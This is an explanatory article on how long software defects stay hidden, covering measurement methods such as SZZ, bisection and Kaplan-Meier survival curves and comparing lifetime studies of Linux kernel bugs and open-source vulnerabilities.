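# How long software defects stay hidden, and whether finding them late costs more

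## What is a hidden defect, and how is its hiding time measured?

A software defect, or bug, is a mistake in a program's code or design that can make the program behave wrongly. Many defects go unnoticed for months or years. Engineers call a defect latent while it is unnoticed in code that a project has released or merged (accepted into its main code). How long defects stay latent affects how far a team can trust code that has caused no trouble so far. It also matters for the common claim, usually credited to the American software engineer Barry Boehm, that a defect costs many times more to fix when it is found later. Both issues matter to people who supervise coding agents, which are AI systems that write and submit code with little human help.

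Published figures for how long defects stay hidden vary widely, partly because studies measure different things. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied vulnerabilities, which are defects that an attacker can exploit. Their results differ by an order of magnitude from those of an earlier automated study by Li and Paxson, which estimated only a lower bound.

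### The dates in a defect's life

In an invented example, a developer at a web shop merges a function that pays refunds on 2 March 2020. The shop stores each amount in the smallest unit of its currency, so the function divides by 100 to turn cents into euros or dollars, the only currencies in use. On 1 September 2021 a colleague switches on sales in Japanese yen, which has no cents. From that day the function can pay the wrong amount. On 20 November 2021 a customer who is owed 5,000 yen receives 50, and does not complain. On 10 January 2022 an accountant notices that refunds and returned goods do not match. A developer finds the cause on 13 January and merges a fix on 17 January, and the shop installs it on its servers on 31 January.

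| Interval | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present but unable to cause a failure | 2 March 2020 | 1 September 2021 | 548 |
| Able to cause a failure, none yet | 1 September 2021 | 20 November 2021 | 80 |
| Failing unnoticed | 20 November 2021 | 10 January 2022 | 51 |
| Discovery latency (introduction to detection) | 2 March 2020 | 10 January 2022 | 679 |
| Time to fix (detection to fix) | 10 January 2022 | 17 January 2022 | 7 |
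| Lifetime (introduction to fix) | 2 March 2020 | 17 January 2022 | 686 |
| Introduction to deployed fix | 2 March 2020 | 31 January 2022 | 700 |

Discovery latency and lifetime are nearly equal here because the shop reacted within a week, but many projects take longer. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had reported. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that fuzzes open-source programs, meaning it runs them on many randomised inputs and watches for crashes. When the data were collected, 22 percent of the bugs had no verified fix, and these had been open for a median of 437 days. For such bugs, lifetime is a poor measure of how long they were hidden.

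Studies also use similar terms for different periods. Alexopoulos and colleagues define a vulnerability's "code lifetime" as the time from the commit (a recorded change to the code) that contributed to it until the commit that fixed it. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of cryptographic libraries, uses "codebase lifetime" for the time until someone notices the vulnerability. It distinguishes this from the "exploitable lifetime", which runs from the release of the faulty code until the affected user installs the patch. Because nobody records when every user installs a patch, the study measures only up to the patch's release and treats the result as a lower bound.

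Even an agreed definition doesn't settle how to measure hiding time when a defect is introduced in stages or disappears for a while. One entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities covers missing checks in several Bluetooth drivers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Five commits spread over eight years introduced them, and Alexopoulos and colleagues measure from the earliest. Another kernel vulnerability appeared in 2015, disappeared about a year later when a developer tidied the code, came back six months after that with a new feature, and was finally fixed within a month. The researchers count the whole period, including the gap, because users of older "stable" versions usually stayed at risk throughout.

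The recorded discovery date of a vulnerability is the date of its first report. An attacker may have found it earlier and kept quiet, so its true latency may be shorter than recorded.

### Fault and failure

In the shop, the division by 100 is a fault, meaning a mistake in the code, and the 50-yen refund is a failure, meaning wrong behaviour that somebody could observe. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a single failure and then cause thousands of them.

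What counts as a failure also depends on the observer. *SyzRetrospector* (Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian, 2024) examines Syzbot, Google's system for continuously fuzzing the Linux kernel. One case is a mismatch, introduced on 3 February 2015, in how the kernel exchanged messages with a USB device. The mismatch only made a request fail silently, whereas Syzbot detects crashes and warnings. On 22 May 2021 a developer added a warning for this mismatch, and Syzbot reported the bug two days later, more than six years after it was introduced.

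Bursey and colleagues therefore split the hiding time into two periods, D1 and D2. D1 runs from the commit that introduced the bug to the "revealing commit", the change that first made it possible for Syzbot to find it. D2 runs from the revealing commit until Syzbot finds the bug. In the shop example, with the accountant in Syzbot's place, D1 would be 548 days and D2 would be 131. For the kernel bugs they report, D1 averaged 331 of the 405 days, so during most of the delay, more runs of the same tests would have found nothing.

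A bug that one tool cannot find may still do harm. A memory leak entered nilfs, a kernel file system, in August 2014. Syzbot could not test nilfs until September 2020, and it found the leak 57 days after it became able to. Anyone who used nilfs in the meantime could have run into the leak. The study also starts D1 no earlier than 22 July 2017, the date of Syzbot's first find, so its average leaves out nearly three years of this leak's existence.

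### Repair effort, damage and the cost of looking

Suppose the developer in the shop spent six hours diagnosing the defect and two correcting it. The repair effort was eight working hours, but the calendar time from report to fix was seven days, most of which went to other work or to waiting.

Damage is the harm the failures caused, which here means underpaid customers, the payments that made up the difference, and perhaps lost trade. It depends on how often the program failed and how much harm each failure did. Search cost is what the shop spends looking for defects through tests, code review, monitoring and the accountant's reconciliation, whether or not it finds any.

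The three costs can change independently. If the accountant had checked the books on 21 November, the damage would have been a single refund, but the repair might still have taken eight hours. To be likely to find the defect that early, the shop would have had to check its books more often, all year, for every kind of error. The claim that a late defect "costs ten times more" is unclear unless we know which of these costs grew.

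### Dating the introduction

Bug reports and corrections carry dates. The introduction does not announce itself, and researchers have to reconstruct it.

The most direct evidence of which commit introduced a defect is a developer's own statement. Since October 2013, Linux kernel developers have marked corrections with a line that begins "Fixes:" and identifies the commit at fault. According to *Submitting patches* in the kernel documentation, the line should give the first 12 characters of the commit's identifier and its one-line summary. Reviewers check the line along with the rest of the change. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, collected 76,046 tagged corrections up to November 2022, and three annotators examined a random sample of 383. In 81 percent, the tag clearly pointed to the cause. In 4 percent, it pointed to a commit that added the functionality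 but not the mistake, which makes the defect look older than it is. Another 5 percent involved incomplete earlier repairs or outside changes. The annotators saw no connection in 2 percent and lacked the expertise to judge 7 percent.

Outside the kernel, developers rarely state which commit introduced a defect. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, filtered 19.6 million commits on the code-hosting site GitHub and kept 1,930 fixes whose developers had clearly identified that commit. Their filter was deliberately strict, but the small number of fixes it found explains why most studies use an algorithm instead.

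That algorithm is SZZ, which takes its name from Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It rests on the assumption that the lines a fix removes are the lines that carried the mistake, and it works in four steps:

1. Find the commits that fix bugs, usually by matching commit messages to reports in a bug tracker.
2. For each fix, list the lines that it deleted or changed.
3. For each of those lines, look up the commit that last wrote it. In Git, the most common system for recording changes, the command for this is *git blame*.
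4. Discard any commit made after the bug report, since it cannot have caused the bug. The remaining commits are the suspects.

In the shop, the fix of 17 January 2022 changes the line that divides by 100, and *git blame* correctly traces that line to 2 March 2020. If a developer had renamed a variable in the line on 14 June 2021, basic SZZ would return the renaming instead, and the apparent discovery latency would fall from 679 days to 210. If the fix had left the old line alone and added a new one above it to handle yen, SZZ would have no line to trace and would return nothing.

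Both errors are common. Lyu and colleagues found that 17.47 percent of the tagged kernel fixes removed no lines, and that more than 13 percent of the commits that introduced a bug had no file in common with the fix. In one case a developer changed a constant that several files shared and forgot to add a unit conversion in one of them, so the mistake lay in a file that the faulty commit never touched. Of 17,552 fixes that basic SZZ got wrong for reasons other than missing lines, the researchers traced 3,115 to an older commit on the same lines, and in 1,489 of these the oldest version was already faulty. In such cases SZZ returns too recent a date, so the measured hiding time is too short.

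Researchers test SZZ against the commits that developers named as the source of a defect. Precision is the share of the commits flagged by SZZ that developers also named, and recall is the share of the developer-named commits that SZZ flagged. On the kernel data, six variants reached a precision of 0.40 to 0.59 and a recall of 0.43 to 0.58.

Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of tool. Rosa and colleagues ran nine variants and tools on up to 1,115 fixes, and recall ranged from 0.19 to 0.72 and precision from 0.09 to 0.73. The extremes partly reflect special circumstances. The tool with the lowest recall handles only Java and ran on just 80 fixes. The tool with the lowest precision produced a very large number of false suspects for a few fixes, and its precision doubles to 0.18 when those fixes are excluded. Without these two tools, recall still ranges from 0.45 to 0.69 and precision from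 0.35 to 0.73. The most precise variant keeps only the latest suspect, which gives the shortest hiding time of any suspect on the list.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, cite a finding that changing only the routine that compares two versions of a file changes SZZ's output for 6 to 13 percent of fixes. SZZ can also fail at its first step, identifying bug fixes. Herbold and colleagues, cited by Lyu and colleagues, found that half of the commits SZZ identified as bug fixes were not, largely because people had filed improvements as bugs.

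*Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) reports the uncertainty openly by giving a minimum and a maximum lifetime for Android vulnerabilities. Some of the maxima exceed 6,000 days, which is longer than Android had existed. Code inherited from older projects or tracing errors could explain this. Alexopoulos and colleagues concede that a heuristic cannot reliably date a single vulnerability, but they reasonably argue that it can estimate the average of a large sample. They tested this on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins were known.

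The third method is bisection. A developer starts with a test that exposes the failure, an old version that passes it, and a new version that fails it. They test the version halfway between, then keep halving the interval until they find the first version that fails. Searching a thousand commits takes about ten tests. Bisection does not depend on which lines a fix changed, and it works before any fix exists.

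Bisection depends on a failure that appears every time. Ding and Le Goues classed 13 percent of the OSS-Fuzz bugs as flaky, meaning that the same input did not reliably reproduce them, and they consider this a conservative count. *How Well Industry-level Cause Bisection Works in Real-world* (2024) compares Syzbot's automatic bisection results for 1,070 bugs with the changes that actually introduced the bugs. Only a third of the results were correct. Unstable reproduction and unreliable triage (sorting crashes by the bug behind them) caused more than 80 percent of the bisection failures.

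Even a perfect bisection can miss the version in which someone wrote the fault, because it finds the first version that fails the test. In the shop, a wrong yen refund first became possible on 1 September 2021, and the accountant discovered the defect 131 days later. The latency of the same defect would therefore be 679 days by a correct "Fixes:" tag, 210 days by SZZ if a renamed variable made it pick the wrong commit, and 131 days by a flawless bisection.

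Other records give hiding times that are too long rather than too short. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) dates vulnerabilities from the range of versions that a security notice lists as affected. Such notices often list every version up to the fixed one, so the resulting times are probably too long, as a footnote in the report notes.

### Defects that nobody has found yet

A dating method works only on defects that have been found. Suppose ten defects enter a program at different times, and four are still undetected when a study ends. The other six were found after 1, 2, 4, 8, 14 and 24 months. The undetected four are 6, 12, 20 and 30 months old at the end of the study, so their latencies are unknown but must exceed those ages. Statisticians call this right-censoring, which means that the study ends before the event happens and provides only a minimum waiting time.

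Dropping the four undetected defects gives a median latency of 6 months for the rest, which is too low because the defects that hide longest are the most likely to be missing. Entering the four at their present ages would also be wrong, because it would treat the end of the study as their date of discovery. The usual remedy is a survival curve, most commonly the Kaplan-Meier curve, which shows the share of defects still undetected at each age. At each age when a defect is discovered, the researcher divides the number still undetected afterward by the number that were undetected and under observation just before. Multiplying these fractions up to a given age gives the share still undetected at that age.

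| Age in months | Undetected and under observation | Found at this age | Share still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 0.90 × 8/9 = 0.80 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 0.80 × 7/8 = 0.70 |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 0.70 × 5/6 = 0.58 |
| 14 | 4 | 1 | 0.58 × 3/4 = 0.44 |
| 24 | 2 | 1 | 0.44 × 1/2 = 0.22 |

Between months 4 and 8, the number of defects under observation falls from seven to six because one undetected defect was only six months old when the study ended. It counts for those six months and then leaves the calculation. The curve passes one half at 14 months, which is the estimated median hiding time and more than double the median for the found defects alone. The estimated share detected by 12 months is 42 percent, compared with 67 percent when only the six found defects are counted. The method assumes that defects that leave the study early would have been found at the same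 rate as those that stayed.

The same ten defects spent a total of 121 months under observation, 53 for the six that were found and 68 for the four that were not. Six discoveries in 121 months is about 5 per 100 defect-months. This rate of discovery among defects not yet found is called the hazard. If defects in a second program were found at 10 per 100 defect-months, the hazard ratio between the second program and the first would be 2. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that defects in the second program are found more slowly. The ratio doesn't measure how many defects people eventually find. Researchers usually estimate it with Cox regression, which adjusts for other differences between the groups and, in its basic form, assumes that the ratio stays the same as defects age.

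The curve's meaning depends on which event it describes. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025), a survival analysis of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, uses resolution as the event, so its curve shows the share not yet fixed. Rahman and colleagues follow lines of code and count any later modification as the event, whether or not it repaired a defect. They also warn that lines from one project tend to change together, so treating each line as independent overstates the certainty of the results, enough to determine some conclusions about agent-written code.

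In the worked example, the researcher knows about the four undetected defects, which is unrealistic. A real researcher can list every line of code, or every reported bug that still lacks a fix, and treat these as censored cases, but cannot list defects that nobody has noticed. A study that starts from fixed defects therefore omits the slowest cases entirely, rather than recording them with incomplete waiting times, and a survival curve cannot restore them. For code merged six months before the study ends, such a study can include only latencies of six months or less.

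This makes recent code appear to have fewer defects than it does. Suppose a 24-month-old release and a 4-month-old release each contained 100 defects when they came out, and people find them at the rate shown in the table above. The older release would have 78 known defects, and the newer one would have 30.

Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta (2021), in *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, traced this effect in 19 open-source projects of the Apache Software Foundation. They call a class (a unit of code in languages such as Java) "snoring" when it looks free of defects only because nobody has found the ones it contains. If a defect is introduced in release 1 and fixed in release 3, its class is labeled clean in any dataset made at the end of release 2. In the project BookKeeper, one class was labeled clean in releases 7 and 8 until a defect discovered after release 11 changed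 both labels. They report that more than 25 percent of defective classes remain unidentified even after a researcher discards the newest half of a project's releases, but they also put the remaining distortion after the same cut at no more than 1 percent. Both figures can be right only if they are percentages of different totals, probably defective classes in one case and all classes in the other.

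The remedy in *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (Ahluwalia, Di Penta and Falessi, 2020) is to distrust recent clean labels. Software that predicts which classes are defective learns from such labels, and its recall rose by about 30 percent when the researchers removed from its training data the classes that looked clean in the latest release. Discarding one more release sometimes helped further, but discarding more than that made the results worse, because too little data remained and what remained was old. The researchers add that comparisons affected by snoring probably fail to identify the best prediction method.

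### Why the mean and the median differ

Suppose people find nine defects after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 12 months, and a tenth after 20 years. The median latency is 3.5 months, but the mean is 28 months, mostly because of the tenth defect. The other nine were each found in less than half the mean time.

Both numbers are correct, but they have different uses. The median indicates how long a typical defect stays hidden. Estimating how many hidden defects a program contains requires the mean. If a team introduces one defect a month and people find them after 28 months on average, then in the long run about 28 are hidden at any time. Using the median of 3.5 months instead would give an estimate of only three or four.

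The gap between the mean and the median depends on how long the slowest cases last. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerability lifetimes fit an exponential distribution fairly well. This is the pattern that arises when the hazard stays constant, and its median is always about 69 percent of its mean. Censoring affects the mean more than the median, because the mean depends on the longest-hidden defects, which a study is most likely to miss. In the example with four undetected defects, the survival curve gives a median of 14 months directly, but it ends with 22 percent of the defects still hidden, so calculating a mean requires a guess about how long those stay hidden. If the hazard stayed at its observed level, the mean would be about 20 months, compared with 9 months for the six found defects alone. A single undetected defect that lasted for decades would make the mean far higher.

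## How long do defects stay hidden?

The largest collection of dated defects comes from the Linux kernel. Developers fixed half of those bugs within about eight months of introducing them, but about one in seven lasted more than five years. Vulnerabilities in large open-source programs last longer, with a median of about three years and an average of about four. Most published figures measure the time from when a defect is introduced until it is fixed, rather than until it is discovered.

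### Kernel errors that a checker can find

In *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (2001), Chou, Yang and colleagues examined 21 versions of the Linux kernel spanning seven years, from 1.0 to 2.4.1. They extended a compiler with checkers that each looked for violations of one rule. They estimated defect lifetimes using three checkers that gave few false alarms.

| Rule | Errors that disappeared | Errors still in version 2.4.1 | Mean lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
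|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not call a function that may wait while holding a lock or with interrupts switched off | 87 | 206 | 2.52 | 2.26 |
| Check that a returned memory address is valid before using it | 267 | 124 | 1.27 | 0.98 |
| Do not put large variables on the kernel's small stack | 69 | 33 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| All three | 423 | 363 | 1.85 | 1.25 |

This method partly overcomes the problem of unnoticed defects, because a checker finds an error in an old version whether or not a kernel developer ever knew about it. The researchers could therefore include the 363 errors still present in the last version and treat them as censored. On their Kaplan-Meier curve, 50 to 60 percent of errors last more than one year and 30 to 40 percent more than two.

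An error's measured lifetime runs from the first examined version that contains it to the last. Most versions were about four months apart, and the longest gap was about a year. Errors introduced and removed between two examined versions are missing from the data, which makes the average lifetime too long. The other errors' measured lifetimes are too short because they cover only the time from first to last sighting, and an error seen in just one version has a measured lifetime of zero. Chou and colleagues expect these effects to partly cancel out.

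The researchers also influenced the result by sending kernel developers several hundred errors they had found in version 2.3.99. That version was the last to contain 95 of the errors, compared with 14 to 76 for each earlier version in the 2.3 series and 4 for version 2.4.0. If the 95 are treated as censored, the mean rises to 2.5 years and the median to 1.7. These values are probably too high, since developers would have fixed some of the 95 without the researchers' reports.

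The errors in version 2.4.1 were on average only about a year old. This is compatible with a mean lifetime of 1.85 years, because those errors were still in the code and their ages covered only part of their lifetimes.

The often-quoted figure of 1.8 years therefore applies to three kinds of low-level mistake in the kernel of the 1990s, not to design mistakes, slow performance or wrong calculations like the one in the refund example. *Faults in Linux* (Palix, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) revisited the study ten years later. By then, the original study's best-known finding, that driver code had up to seven times as many of certain faults as other parts of the kernel, had prompted much work on more reliable drivers. People also used Linux in a much wider range of environments. Both changes are reasons not to apply the lifetimes reported in 2001 to later kernels.

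### Kernel bugs that developers traced

Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, measured how long Linux kernel bugs stay hidden using the "Fixes:" tags in which developers name the commit at fault. She began with about 10,000 fixes from 2025, then expanded the sample to every usable tag from April 2005, when the kernel moved to Git, to January 2026. This gave her 125,183 pairs of a faulty commit and its fix, of which 123,696 had a plausible lifetime.

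| | Fixes made in 2025 | All fixes, 2005–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 9,876 | 125,183 |
| Mean lifetime | 2.8 years | 2.1 years |
| Median lifetime | 1.0 year | 0.7 years |
| Longer than 5 years | 19.4% | 13.5% |
| Longer than 10 years | 6.6% | 4.2% |

In the full set, 57 percent of the bugs lasted less than a year and 86.5 percent less than five. The median lifetime was only a third of the mean. If the hazard, the rate at which surviving bugs are fixed, were constant, the median would be 69 percent of the mean. Given the actual mean, developers would also have fixed only 38 percent of the bugs within a year, and fewer than 1 percent would have lasted more than ten. The hazard must therefore fall as bugs age. Of the bugs that survived their first year, nearly a third survived their fifth, and nearly a third of those survived their tenth.

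The longest lifetime in the set is 20.7 years, for a buffer overflow (a write beyond the end of a memory area) in ethtool, the kernel's interface for configuring network devices. That is also the full length of the Git history that Qu searched, which begins in April 2005. Any bug already in the code by then is dated to that month, so its real lifetime may be longer. A better-documented case is a memory leak in netfilter, the part of the kernel that filters network traffic. A developer introduced it in August 2006 while fixing a different bug, and another developer fixed it in August 2025.

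Most of the bugs in Qu's data are ordinary, and some are trivial. Qu often calls them vulnerabilities, but only 158 of the records have a number from the public vulnerability catalogue. In a follow-up, *Who Writes the Bugs?* (2026), Qu grouped 10,000 commit messages by meaning and found that fixes for typos, compiler warnings and failed builds formed a separate group with short lifetimes. She also found that the developer who introduced a bug fixed it in 30 percent of cases, after 0.88 years on average, compared with 2.59 years when somebody else fixed it. The median gives a slip noticed a few days after merging the same weight as a flaw from 2006.

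The set is also selective. Only about 28 percent of the roughly 448,000 kernel commits that mention a fix in some form have a proper tag, and Qu suspects that the tagged bugs are more serious than the rest. Defects that reviewers caught on the kernel's mailing list before the merge are missing too, because Git records only the accepted version of a change.

### Why the fixes of 2025 gave a longer average

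Qu attributes the mean of 2.8 years in her first sample to a backlog of old bugs. Along with new bugs, developers in 2025 fixed some that had been in the kernel for one or two decades, and these raised the average. Differences between parts of the kernel support her explanation. Networking bugs averaged 5.2 years in the 2025 sample and 2.9 in the full history, while graphics bugs averaged 1.4 years in both.

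She concludes that the 2025 sample was the biased one. However, the full history is also biased, because bugs fixed in its early years cannot have long recorded lifetimes. The Git history starts in April 2005, so any bug fixed in 2008 has a recorded lifetime of less than four years.

A hypothetical program shows how much this can matter. Suppose developers add 100 defects a year from the start of 2005. They fix half of these after six months and the other half after exactly ten years, so the true mean lifetime is 5.25 years. In 2024 they make 50 quick fixes and 50 slow ones, and the average lifetime of the defects fixed that year is the correct 5.25 years. Over the whole period 2005–2024, they make nearly 1,000 quick fixes but only 500 slow ones, because no slow fix could happen before 2015. The average for this larger sample is 3.7 years, which is too low.

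The real kernel has grown, so any single year of fixes contains too many young bugs, which makes the 2025 average too low. Developers also began to use the tags only in October 2013, which removes many short lifetimes from the early years and makes the full-history average too high. Neither 2.8 nor 2.1 years is an unbiased estimate of how long a bug merged today will last, but the difference between them shows that the choice of which fixes to count alone can change the mean by a third.

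### Whether developers now find bugs sooner

Grouped by the year in which developers introduced them, the same bugs seem to show dramatic progress.

| Year introduced | Share found within a year | Mean lifetime (years) | Known bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0% | 9.9 | 1,033 |
| 2014 | 31% | 3.9 | 3,991 |
| 2018 | 54% | 1.7 | 11,334 |
| 2022 | 69% | 0.8 | 11,090 |

The means are not comparable, as Qu warns. By January 2026, a bug introduced in 2022 could not have stayed hidden for much more than four years, so the data did not yet include bugs that take longer to find. She considers the share of bugs found within a year a fairer measure, and she attributes its rise to automatic testing, better code analysis and more reviewers.

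This measure also has serious problems. The zero for 2010 almost certainly results from the tags, because a developer who fixed a 2010 bug in 2011 had no such tag. Most of the 1,033 known bugs from 2010 therefore lasted about three years or more, and their mean of 9.9 years describes only those longer-lived bugs. If developers adopted the tag gradually, the figure for 2014 is too low for the same reason.

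For 2022, the error goes in the opposite direction. The 69 percent is the share of bugs known so far, about 7,650 out of 11,090. If developers eventually find another 3,100 bugs from that year, the share will fall to 54 percent, the current figure for 2018.

Developers found about 6,100 of the bugs introduced in 2018 within a year, and about 7,650 of those introduced in 2022, a rise of a quarter. Later discoveries cannot change these counts. Developers may have become faster at finding bugs, but they may also have introduced more bugs or tagged more of their fixes. A fairer comparison would follow each year's bugs for the same length of time, say three years, and would start only after tagging had become routine.

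### Security flaws

Alexopoulos and colleagues studied vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects written mainly in C and C++, each with at least 100 entries in the public catalogue. They linked 5,914 of 11,959 vulnerabilities to the commits that fixed them and obtained a lifetime for 5,436.

They had to estimate when most of these vulnerabilities were introduced. They used *git blame* to trace the lines that a fix removed and lines next to the code it added. They then averaged the dates of the commits they found, weighting each by how often *git blame* returned it. If three traces lead to a commit from January 2015 and one leads to a commit from January 2019, the estimated introduction is January 2016. For vulnerabilities whose origin they knew, the estimated lifetimes were 117 days too long on average. Errors for individual vulnerabilities were much larger, with a standard deviation of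 932 days.

The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, or 4.1 years, and the median was 1,078 days. The projects differed by a factor of four.

| Project | Vulnerabilities with a known fix | Mean (days) | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium (web browser) | 1,580 | 758 | 585 |
| Firefox (web browser) | 1,498 | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux kernel | 1,473 | 1,733 | 1,364 |
| PostgreSQL (database) | 76 | 2,337 | 2,140 |
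| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 144 | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| tcpdump (network traffic recorder) | 115 | 3,169 | 3,236 |

The two browsers and the kernel account for 77 percent of the vulnerabilities, so they largely determine the overall mean. If every project counts equally, the mean rises to 1,943 days.

The exponential curve fitted to these lifetimes gives the share of vulnerabilities still in the code *t* days after their introduction as roughly e^(−*t*/1501), which is 30 percent after five years. The fit is excellent up to about 4,200 days, or more than eleven years. Six percent of the vulnerabilities lasted longer than that.

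Kernel vulnerabilities in this study lasted 4.7 years on average, more than twice as long as the kernel bugs in Qu's data. The estimated dates explain only part of the difference, because the mean was still 3.6 years for the 885 vulnerabilities whose origin was on record. A more likely reason is that the catalogue leaves out many vulnerabilities that were found quickly. Alexopoulos and colleagues note that bugs often get no catalogue number if developers fix them before the next release. Vulnerabilities may therefore be no harder to find than other bugs, even though their recorded lifetimes are longer.

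An earlier study by Li and Paxson, published in 2017, found much shorter lifetimes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They calculated the median lifetime in each project, and the median of those medians was 438 days. About a third of the vulnerabilities lasted more than three years. Li and Paxson dated each vulnerability from the most recent change to any line that the fix altered or deleted, so in the example with four traces they would have chosen January 2019. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this lower-bound method on vulnerabilities of known origin and found that its estimates were 347 days too short on average.

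Alexopoulos and colleagues found a median of 1,078 days, about two and a half times the earlier figure of 438. If each of their projects counts equally, the average of the medians is 1,731 days, about four times the earlier figure. Both differences are well below the order of magnitude they describe. A shortfall of roughly a year explains part of the difference. The rest may come from the choice of software, because most of the 682 projects had a single vulnerability in the data, and a small web plug-in counted as much as the Linux kernel.

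GitHub (2020) reported that vulnerabilities in published packages, the ready-made components that programmers build into their own software, often go undetected for more than four years. TechRadar's *Most security vulnerabilities take years to see the light of day* gives the figure as 218 weeks. According to SecurityWeek, the report covered repositories that use one of six package systems, including npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. The 218-week figure is probably too high, because it relies on lists of affected versions.

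The GitHub figure ends at disclosure. A fix typically followed in just over four weeks, about 2 percent of the whole lifetime, so for vulnerabilities of this kind, lifetime is a good substitute for discovery latency. GitHub compared its result with a report by the research institute RAND on "zero-day" exploits, which are attack methods for flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. Some of those exploits survived for five years before anyone disclosed them. That period starts when somebody builds the exploit, so the flaw itself must be older.

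Vulnerabilities also seem to be getting older. Alexopoulos and colleagues report that the average lifetime of vulnerabilities fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days per year. The rise was clear in Chromium, the kernel and the Apache web server, but not in Firefox, which showed no increase. This trend appears to contradict Qu's finding because the two studies group the data differently. As a program ages, the defects fixed each year can include older ones, while defects introduced in a recent year cannot yet be old. Neither trend proves that developers have become better or worse at finding defects.

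Alexopoulos and colleagues think developers probably introduce vulnerabilities at least as fast as they used to. If lifetimes were rising because developers introduced fewer vulnerabilities and were working through the old ones, young vulnerabilities should have become scarcer among the fixes, and the distribution of lifetimes should have changed shape. Instead, it stayed exponential as its mean rose. However, the researchers also found that the average age of all code exceeded the average lifetime of vulnerabilities, and that the difference was growing in Chromium. They read this as a possible sign that the oldest parts of a program eventually become nearly free of vulnerabilities.

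### The datasets compared

| Source | Sample | Interval | Result | Long-lived share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | 786 errors of three kinds in the Linux kernel | First to last examined version with the error | Mean 1.85 years, median 1.25 | 30–40% over 2 years |
| Qu | 125,183 tagged kernel bugs | Commit that the developer named to the fix | Mean 2.1 years, median 0.7 | 13.5% over 5 years |
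| Li and Paxson | 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 projects | Latest earlier change to the repaired lines to the fix | Median of project medians 1.2 years | About a third over 3 years |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,436 vulnerabilities in 11 projects | Known or estimated introduction to the last fixing commit | Mean 4.1 years, median 3.0 | 6% over 11.5 years |
| GitHub | Vulnerabilities in open-source packages | Earliest version listed as affected to disclosure | Typically 4.2 years | Not reported |

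The means differ by a little more than a factor of two, but the medians by a factor of four. Much of that spread depends on how many quickly found defects each study includes. Qu excluded only bugs that developers fixed on the same day, so her data include thousands of bugs fixed within weeks, which lower the median. The compiler checkers often missed errors that lasted less than four months, and the vulnerability catalogue leaves out many flaws that never reached a release. In both of those datasets the median is about 70 percent of the mean, close to what a constant hazard would give.

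The kernel median of eight months is the closest comparison for a team that has just merged a change. The figures for released vulnerabilities are probably a better guide for software that users have been running for some time, because most of the defects that surface quickly have already been found.

### Application software and online services

Ordinary bugs in application programs have been studied much less than kernel bugs. The vulnerability studies include browsers, databases and encryption libraries, but vulnerabilities are a special kind of defect that paid researchers and attackers look for. Falessi and colleagues studied ordinary defects in Apache projects, but they tracked them from release to release, and releases vary too much in length to be converted into days.

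Discovery latency differs from the "time to detect" that companies running online services often track for incidents such as outages. Time to detect runs from when the service begins to fail until an alarm or a person notices. In the refund example, the time to detect was 51 days, while the discovery latency was 679 days.

The difference can be far greater. Suppose a ticket seller merges a faulty routine in January that fails only under the heavy traffic of late November, and an alarm sounds four minutes after the first error. The time to detect is four minutes, but the defect stayed hidden for ten months. A company can have excellent monitoring and still run code full of old defects, because monitoring detects failures and most latent defects are not causing any.

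An average time to detect also covers a different set of events, including power cuts and other incidents that no software defect caused. It leaves out defects that have not yet led to an incident, and it counts a defect three times if it causes three outages. To calculate discovery latency from the same records, a company would have to name the responsible change in each incident report and look up when developers merged it.

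The largest gap is closed business software, such as the payroll, insurance and stock-control systems that companies write for their own use. None of the datasets in the table includes any. Researchers need a full history of changes and a reliable list of fixes, and companies rarely publish either. The public record is incomplete even for proprietary programs on general sale because, as Alexopoulos and colleagues note, vendors sometimes repair a vulnerability without announcing it.

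Defects in such systems could well stay hidden for longer than in the kernel, because fewer people run the software and no outsiders read the code or test it for fun. But an employee who sees a wrong payslip has a strong reason to complain and knows whom to call. Companies also retire internal programs, and any defects not found by then are never counted.

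## Why do some defects surface within days and others after years?

Running a program reveals a defect only if three conditions hold. The faulty code must run, the input or timing must make it behave wrongly, and a person or an automatic check must recognise the behaviour as wrong. In the refund example, the faulty division ran harmlessly until the shop began to sell in yen, and the first underpaid customer didn't complain. These conditions don't apply to defects found by reading the code.

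### The discovery rate as a product

Each condition contributes one factor to the rate at which people discover a defect:

discoveries per day = uses per day × probability that a use triggers the defect × probability that someone recognises the failure

Suppose the shop handles 200 refunds a day and its program has two more defects. One makes the program ignore vouchers, so every customer who paid partly by voucher gets the wrong amount. The other makes it pay twice when two employees approve the same refund within a few milliseconds of each other.

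| | Voucher defect | Double payment |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds per day | 200 | 200 |
| Refunds that trigger the defect | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wrong refunds | 4 a day | 1 every 500 days |
| Wrong refunds that someone recognises | 1 in 3 | 1 in 10 |
| Discoveries per day | 1.33 | 0.0002 |
| Mean wait until discovery | 18 hours | 5,000 days (13.7 years) |

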